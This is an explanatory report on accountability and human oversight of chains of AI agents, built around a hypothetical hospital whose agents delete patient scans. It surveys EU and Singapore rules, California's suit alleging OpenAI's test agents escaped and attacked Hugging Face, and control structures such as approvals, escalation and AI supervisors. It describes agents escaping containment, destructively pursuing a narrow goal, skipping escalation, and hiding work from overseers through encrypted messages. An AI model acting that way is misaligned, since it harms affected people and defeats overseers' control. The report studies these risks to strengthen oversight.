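The Act's main duties on human oversight apply to systems it classes as high-risk. As adopted in 2024, Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, avoid relying on it too much, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, report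 serious incidents and keep any logs they control for at least six months.

These duties do not apply yet. The EU published *Regulation 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, on 24 July 2026, according to EUR-Lex, the EU's official legal database. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that it took effect three days later. Lawmakers give late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities as reasons for the change in the regulation's text. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the new timetable covers the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, which include Articles 14 and 26.

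| Type of high-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in listed fields, such as employment, education and access to essential services | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems that form part of regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

A storage clean-up probably belongs to neither group, even in a hospital. If so, the AI Act would not require anyone to oversee the deletion of the scans, even after 2027. Providers and deployers do already have a more general duty to take measures to support AI literacy among the staff who operate their systems, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026).

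Other laws matter more to the patient. Under EU data protection law, a hospital must protect personal data against accidental loss. If a company handles the data for the hospital and brings in a second company to help, the first remains fully liable to the hospital if the second fails in its duties. This rule closely resembles the subagent rule, but it applies between firms, not between their agents.

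Medsker and Virmani see the delay, and the withdrawal of a proposed AI Liability Directive, as a retreat from accountability. The retreat is only partial, because the EU's new product liability directive treats software as a product and lets people claim for injuries from defective products without proving that the manufacturer was careless. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

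### What Singapore recommends

Singapore's government launched guidance specifically for AI agents in January 2026. In *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the ministry responsible, MDDI, emphasised that humans are ultimately accountable. Organisations do not have to follow the guidance, but they remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

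The current version of Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (Infocomm Media Development Authority, 2026) holds accountable the organisations that deploy agents and the people who oversee them. Under the framework, deployers should use contracts to specify the obligations of each company that supplies the model, platform, tools or finished system. If a supplier's agent is too opaque, the deployer should look for an alternative or restrict what the agent can access.

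IMDA also recommends dividing responsibility within an organisation. Senior leaders decide what agents may be used for, product teams build and test them, security teams set protections, and users follow the policies and report problems. In the case of the scans, this would hold several people accountable, each for what they could decide, which is fairer to the manager than naming a single reviewer.

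The guidance is less helpful when agents direct other agents. IMDA wants every agent to have a unique identity tied to a supervising agent, a human user or a department. If a subagent were tied only to its orchestrator, an investigator would trace it to another piece of software, so the hospital would need a further link to a person. IMDA acknowledges that existing identity systems have difficulty with agents that create subagents.

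IMDA lists permanently deleting data as one example of an irreversible action that should need human approval. If the hospital had followed this advice, someone would have had to approve deleting the scans. IMDA also accepts that people can't continuously oversee every agent at scale, and suggests tracking how often reviewers overrule agents and how long reviewers take to respond.

One of its case studies shows how a company can keep approvals manageable. Dayos, a software company based in Singapore, sorted its internal IT requests by how bad a mistake would be, whether staff could reverse it and whether a person could realistically review it. An agent handles the 60% that carry the least risk, such as password resets, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, an engineer must approve the agent's proposed fix. The agent doesn't touch the remaining 10%, which include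 security changes. An engineer therefore answers for a limited number of decisions and has a written diagnosis to read before each one.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC over the July break-in at Hugging Face and other incidents. A court in the state may soon have to consider whether a company is responsible for an attack by agents that nobody told to attack. The state would still have to prove the allegations in the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*.

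California alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It says that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. The state also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the further allegation that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

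The California Attorney General rejects the idea of "rogue" AI and calls the episode OpenAI's attack. The state's argument is essentially a legal version of the reply to Matthias. The state claims only that OpenAI could have expected something of this sort, not that it could have predicted each step.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, as Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. Pusateri said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards, and would keep working with the attorney general's office, but the state accuses the company of obstructing its investigation. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, also quotes OpenAI as saying it had notified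 the affected organisations.

California relies on its Unfair Competition Law and its law on public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. It seeks court orders to end the alleged practices, the return of money obtained improperly, the surrender of any resulting profits, and penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted 80 incidents, each as one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000. They could be far larger if it counted a violation for every customer OpenAI had misled. For a company of OpenAI's size, an order to change how it tests models could matter more than either sum.

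This case is simpler than the hospital's in one respect, because there was no separate customer or software company to share the blame. OpenAI trained the models, ran the agents, designed the test and controlled the environment meant to contain them. If a hospital's agents had broken into another company while running on OpenAI's model, a court would also have to decide how much depended on the hospital's instructions and on the limits the software company set.

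## Control structures and meaningful human control

A hospital that is responsible for what its AI agents do will want someone to keep control of them. The right to approve or refuse their actions isn't enough, because the person with that right may have no time to use it or may not know what they are approving. Policy-makers call the stronger kind of control "meaningful human control", a term from the debate about weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves.

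### What makes control meaningful

The campaign group Article 36 proposed that humans, not computers, should stay in control of decisions to use lethal force, and so remain morally responsible for them. Many governments and scholars agreed, but had no detailed account of what this control required. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) offered one based on the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory that people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone whose phobia keeps them indoors when a person outside needs help fails the first requirement, and someone acting under brainwashing fails the second.

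Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turn these requirements into two conditions for a system. Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the humans behind it and to the facts that bear on those reasons, so that it would behave differently if the reasons or the facts were different. This requirement applies however many models, programs and devices stand between a person and the effects.

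A system can get the right answers without meeting this condition. One image classifier learned to tell wolves from huskies by looking for snow, because most of the wolf photographs it learned from had snow in the background, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A subagent that spares files on volumes labelled clinical has the same weakness, because it tracks the labels rather than what patients need and protects the right files only as long as the labels are correct.

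The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system be able to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also be able to understand that others may justifiably blame them for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case in which nobody meets the condition, because the programmers know a weapon's limits but think the commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept the responsibility but overestimate the weapon. At the hospital, the software company's engineers may know that the agents rely on labels but leave deletion decisions to the manager, who accepts responsibility but assumes the agents look inside the files.

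A person can have meaningful control over a system from a distance by setting the conditions under which it runs, while someone who sits beside it and presses a button whenever a light comes on may have none. Meaningful control does not guarantee good results. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control over it, which is why the commander is to blame. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) describes the purpose of the concept as avoiding responsibility gaps, and the commander's case leaves no such gap.

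The definition also does not specify whose reasons a system should track. The manager wants savings, clinicians want quick access to records, and patients want the hospital to keep their scans, so people who accept the tracking condition can still disagree about whether the agents meet it.

### Four tests for a delegation chain

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, have worked on turning the tracking condition into design requirements for cars that can switch between human and automated driving. For a chain of AI agents, the two conditions suggest four questions about any important choice:

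1. Can a human see the choice?
2. Can that person understand it?
3. Can they change it in time?
4. Can they refuse without penalty?

The first two follow mainly from tracing, which needs a person who understands what the agents may do. The third follows from tracking, because the chain doesn't respond to the manager's reasons if the manager's answer arrives after the deletion. Revoking an agent's permissions, for example, stops only actions it hasn't yet taken. The fourth matters because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want someone in the chain who is motivated as well as able to prevent harm. A manager who loses a bonus whenever a refusal reduces the savings has a reason to approve.

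An approval that fails these tests may only create a moral crumple zone. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* notes that giving people explanations or confidence scores has not reliably improved joint performance, so a longer message from the orchestrator may not help the manager pass the second test.

The manager should ask these questions before the agents start. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that users have a duty to check whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers have a duty to make this check possible. Encrypted messages between agents, as in OpenAI's multi-agent feature, make this check harder.

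### Five ways to keep a human in charge

The table applies the first three tests to the scans under five control structures. It leaves out the fourth because that depends mostly on how the hospital treats the person who refuses.

| Structure | Does the manager see the choice? | Is there time to understand it? | Can the manager change it before the deletion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | Yes, among thousands of others | No | Yes |
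| Approve a plan | Only if the plan mentions such files | Yes, for what the plan covers | Only by noticing it during the work |
| Reserve some decisions | Only if the labelling catches it | Yes, if few decisions are reserved | Yes |
| Escalate when an agent is unsure | Only if the subagent has doubts and its question reaches the manager | Yes, if questions are few | Yes |
| Use AI supervisors | Only if a supervisor reports it | Depends on the report | Only if the supervisor can hold the action |

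**Approving every action.** If the agents make 2,000 decisions in an eight-hour day and the manager must approve each one, the manager has about 14 seconds per decision, without breaks. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports a fact-checking experiment in which people took an average of 47 seconds to check one short statement. At that speed, 2,000 checks would take about 26 hours.

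The manager formally fills every gap in the instructions, but in practice the agents fill most of them, because someone with 14 seconds per request can do little but approve. Anthropic reports that users sometimes tune out repeated requests even when a task needs only dozens of actions. Requests also arrive without context, so a manager who reads "Delete folder 8841 on volume 9" can't tell from it that the folder contains scans, or that the agents have already deleted the only other copy. This structure takes up a manager's whole day and may protect the hospital little better than no review. It works well for a task with 40 decisions a day, which leaves 12 minutes for each.

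Anthropic introduced Plan Mode in Claude Code, its coding agent, partly to reduce the number of approval requests. Claude first shows the user what it intends to do. The user can edit the plan before approving it and can still intervene while Claude works. Anthropic finds that people tend to want to judge the overall strategy more than individual steps.

The manager might spend half an hour reviewing a plan for the storage project, and could use that time to ask whether anyone had checked the volume labels. But a plan is another incomplete contract, in which the manager settles the strategy and the agents fill the remaining gaps, including those that appear only after work begins. A plan to delete everything on volumes 1 to 12 that nobody has opened for five years sounds sensible to someone who believes the labels, but it would delete the scans. The manager's right to intervene later helps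 only if the manager notices something wrong, and Anthropic acknowledges that work is harder to follow when several subagents do it in parallel.

**Reserving some decisions.** A reserved decision is one that agents must leave to a human. If 1% of the 2,000 decisions are irreversible, and the manager can properly review 40 decisions a day, the manager can review all 20 irreversible decisions in four hours. The agents decide whatever their instructions leave open in the other 1,980, and people can undo the mistakes they notice in time.

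Whoever decides which 20 decisions are irreversible gains real authority. If the orchestrator does the labelling and mistakenly treats the scans as backed up, it will label their deletion reversible and the manager will never see that decision. The labelling must also avoid false alarms, because after the 20 irreversible decisions the manager has time for only 20 more, about 1% of the reversible ones. If the labelling wrongly flagged 5% of the reversible decisions, the manager would have 119 decisions to review and only four minutes for each.

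Under a fixed rule, such as reserving every permanent deletion, whoever writes the rule does the labelling instead of the agents. But in a storage clean-up, deletions might make up half of all decisions instead of 1%. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest instead changing the surroundings so that hard choices come up less often. A self-driving car that can't deal safely with cyclists could stay under meaningful control if it had its own lane. Similarly, the holding area for deleted files could let the hospital reserve only the decision to empty it.

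**Escalating when an agent is unsure.** Agents can also decide when to ask. Anthropic trains Claude to pause in ambiguous situations instead of making assumptions. Claude checks in about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones, while users interrupt it only slightly more often. Asking only when unsure takes less of people's time than asking about everything, and people decide the points that the agent recognises as unclear.

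The agent fills any gaps in its instructions that it doesn't ask about, so the structure fails when an agent is wrong but not in doubt. The subagent has a label that says "non-clinical" and a record of seven years without use, so it may find no reason to ask. In Huang and colleagues' tests, agents asked for clarification in only about 4% of runs when their instructions omitted a limit. A subagent's question may also go to the orchestrator, which can answer it without telling the manager.

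Finding out when an agent's confidence deserves trust also takes human effort, though this is less obvious. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) studies rules for releasing an AI system's answers or passing them to experts, and derives a minimum for the human effort that safe automation requires. By a standard calculation, the hospital would have to check about 300 of an agent's confident decisions and find no errors to be 95% sure that fewer than 1% of such decisions are wrong. At 12 minutes each, the checks would take 60 hours.

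The hospital could have another AI agent read all 2,000 decisions, block the bad ones and report to the manager. This would raise computing costs, but the manager might need only an hour a day to read the reports. The supervising agent would then fill many of the gaps, because it would decide what counts as a bad decision and what to report. If it runs on the same model as the subagents, it may overlook the same things. If it only reads a log of completed actions, it will report the scans after they have gone.

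The manager can check the supervisor by reviewing a random sample of its decisions. A sample of 40 is good for finding common faults, but if 1% of the decisions are bad, there is only a one in three chance that the sample contains any of them.

### Dividing decisions between people and AI

Agarwal and colleagues tested the idea behind escalation, that an AI system should decide when it is confident and leave the rest to people. In July 2024, they asked 1,501 people in the United States to judge whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true. Participants could look things up and earned more for correct answers. They also saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each statement was true. GPT-4o had no internet access, and the researchers had adjusted its estimates to match how often such statements were true.

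The researchers used the results to predict the best way to divide the work, then tested five arrangements on about 2,000 other people. In the arrangements that used automation, the AI made the decision when it put the probability of truth below about a third or above about two thirds. The table leaves out a version that showed people only one of three probabilities, which worked about as well as the version that showed them the exact figure.

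| Who decided | Correct |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's estimate | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's estimate | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without its estimate | 74.7% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people with its estimate | 74.9% |

People did better than the AI on statements it was unsure about and worse on those it was confident about. They lost accuracy mainly by trusting their own judgement too much. In the first round, 29% of the statements they called definitely false were true. Dividing the decisions between people and the AI helped more than having them work on the decisions together. Once the AI handled the cases it was confident about, showing people its estimate for the rest made almost no difference.

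Agarwal and colleagues also projected results for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, with web search. They assumed that people would respond to any given AI estimate as they had before, rather than running a new experiment. The model alone would get 86.4% right. If people made every decision with its help, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. The best division would send 13.9% of statements to people and reach 86.7%. Sol's true accuracy is probably higher, because 12 of the 20 apparent errors the researchers checked came from wrong or ambiguous answers in the database.

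If the hospital's decisions followed the same pattern, sending 13.9% of 2,000 decisions to the manager would mean 278 reviews a day, about seven times what the manager can do properly. The hospital would get fewer than ten additional decisions right. That would be hard to justify on accuracy alone, and even stronger models have appeared since.

### Who should decide last

When several people or systems check the same work in turn, each can correct errors and add new ones. Zhong (2025), in *Optimal Integration*, shows that their order should depend on how well each one corrects errors relative to how often it introduces new ones. In the simplest case, as Hadfield and Koh explain, each one's score is its probability of correcting an error divided by its probability of adding one, and those with higher scores should decide later.

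Suppose 20% of a subagent's decisions are wrong. The manager corrects 60% of the wrong decisions but makes 5% of the correct ones wrong, for a score of 12 (60/5). An AI reviewer corrects 80% and makes 2% wrong, for a score of 40 (80/2). The numbers are invented, but the ranking follows Zhong's rule.

| Who reviews the decisions | Still wrong afterwards |
|---|---|
| Manager, then AI | 4.2% |
| AI only | 5.6% |
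| AI, then manager | 7.0% |

The manager improves the result by going first and makes it worse by going last. Many organisations do the opposite and give a person final approval. That made sense when people introduced fewer errors than AI systems did. In December 2025, Hadfield and Koh still thought the last decision-maker was likely to be human, though not inevitably. Zhong finds that generative AI is more likely to take the final position, although its tendency to make things up is a risk.

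If the hospital does put a person last, Zhong's results suggest that this person should put in more effort than those who decide earlier and concentrate on not adding errors, while the earlier people can concentrate on finding them. A manager who signs off a queue of decisions at the end of a long day is unlikely to work that way.

### Changing an agent's authority as evidence arrives

A division of decisions that suits one model may not suit its replacement. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (Dixon, 2026) proposes that an organisation keep adjusting how much weight it gives to an AI system's recommendations. The weight runs from 0 (following a procedure the organisation has already validated) to 1 (following the AI). For example, an AI might recommend that a hospital move 600 files to cheaper storage when the validated procedure would move 200. With a weight of 0.25, the hospital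 moves 300.

Dixon separates the confidence an AI reports from the weight the organisation gives its judgement. That weight depends mainly on the system's record and on how much harm a mistake could do, so an agent can't gain authority just by sounding certain. This addresses part of the weakness in escalation, where a confident agent decides alone.

Dixon compared this policy with five simpler ones in simulations. When the AI was persistently poor, a simple rule that pulled every decision towards the existing procedure did best. The adaptive policy scored highest when the AI was fragile, improving or good. This is partly expected, because the score measured the objective that the policy tries to maximise.

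The method suits decisions about amounts, such as how much to invest. It works less well for yes-or-no choices, such as whether to delete a scan, because the hospital can't carry them out in part. For those, the hospital could instead use the weight to set the share of cases that an agent decides alone. Either way, it needs good evidence of the agent's performance, and checking the agent's work can spoil that evidence.

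### Corrections that hide an agent's decline

In *Minimal Oversight*, Azevedo (2026) calls this problem masking. In one example, an agent's measured success rate is 67% and a reviewer catches 70% of its errors. The finished work is then 90% correct, so anyone who judges the agent by the finished work will overestimate its success rate by 35%.

Masking gets worse with several layers of review. Suppose a subagent gets 67% of its work right, and an orchestrator and an AI supervisor each catch 70% of the errors that reach them. The manager sees work that is about 97% correct. If the subagent's own success rate then drops to 40%, perhaps after a model update, the manager still sees work that is about 95% correct. The manager might reasonably decide that the subagent needs less checking, and would discover how poorly it performs only after reducing the checks.

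Azevedo's remedy is to base an agent's authority on its uncorrected work. The hospital would need to record what each subagent proposed before another agent changed it, rather than rely only on the orchestrator's final report.

Azevedo also derives the share of work that someone must review to reach a target:

(target − agent's own success rate) ÷ (agent's error rate × share of errors the reviewer catches)

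If the target is 80%, the agent gets 55% right by itself and the reviewer catches 65% of the errors, the share of decisions that need review is 0.25 ÷ (0.45 × 0.65), or about 85%. At 2,000 decisions a day, that is about 1,700 reviews. No manager could do this many, so the hospital would need an AI supervisor, a better subagent or a lower target. The formula also counts all errors equally, although the hospital might accept 400 misplaced training videos but not one missing scan.

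### When human review makes decisions worse

Once an AI system makes better decisions than its reviewers, their corrections can do more harm than good. In *When Humans Add Negative Value*, the web-design expert Jakob Nielsen (2025) argues that organisations should abandon or drastically reduce the practice of keeping a human in the loop, because people already make AI perform worse in many cases, especially in analytical tasks. Nielsen still sees benefits from people and AI working together in creative fields, but expects them to shrink.

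Agarwal and colleagues' estimates support this for fact-checking. The drop in accuracy from 86.4% to 83.0% would mean 68 more wrong decisions out of 2,000. The hospital also cannot assume that professional reviewers would do much better, because the managers in Wiles and colleagues' experiment missed most of the errors in documents from their own fields.

The main reply is that accuracy isn't the only reason for human control. Every statement in the fact-checking experiment had a right answer. Agarwal and colleagues point out that the statements were also politically neutral and that the participants' aims matched the researchers', apart from the effort involved. In a delegation chain, people also need protection against agents that are good at pursuing the wrong goal. Hadfield and Koh stress that nobody can be sure what AI agents are optimising, even when developers built them for a particular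 purpose.

If the orchestrator treats "cut storage costs by 10%" as the whole goal, a more capable subagent will find and delete the scans more efficiently. It won't escalate the decision, because it has no reason for doubt by its own standard. An AI supervisor with the same goal would approve. Zhong's rule doesn't help either, because ranking decision-makers by their errors requires people to agree first on what counts as an error.

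This reply justifies some human control but not necessarily the review of every decision. Suppose the 68 additional errors cost the hospital $10 each, or $680 a day, and that each day there is a one in 1,000 chance that the agents start to pursue a mistaken goal that would cost $1 million. If full review would stop this half the time, it would prevent an expected loss of $500 a day, less than the $680 cost of the errors it adds. Now suppose that instead of reviewing individual decisions, the manager checks each day what the agents are trying to achieve and stops them if the goal is wrong. Even if this caught only a third of mistaken goals, it would prevent an expected loss of about $333 a day without adding the 68 errors.

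Full review could be worthwhile if mistaken goals were more likely or more harmful, but only if the reviewer actually examined each decision. Someone who approves a decision every 14 seconds would catch few mistaken goals, though they would also add few errors.

The right to make the last correction is also separate from the right to stop the work. The hospital could follow Zhong's rule by letting an AI reviewer make the last correction to ordinary files, while the manager kept the power to change the goal, halt the project or withdraw the agents' access. The manager would seldom need that power, so the hospital should test it by stopping the agents on an ordinary day and checking that every subagent has stopped.
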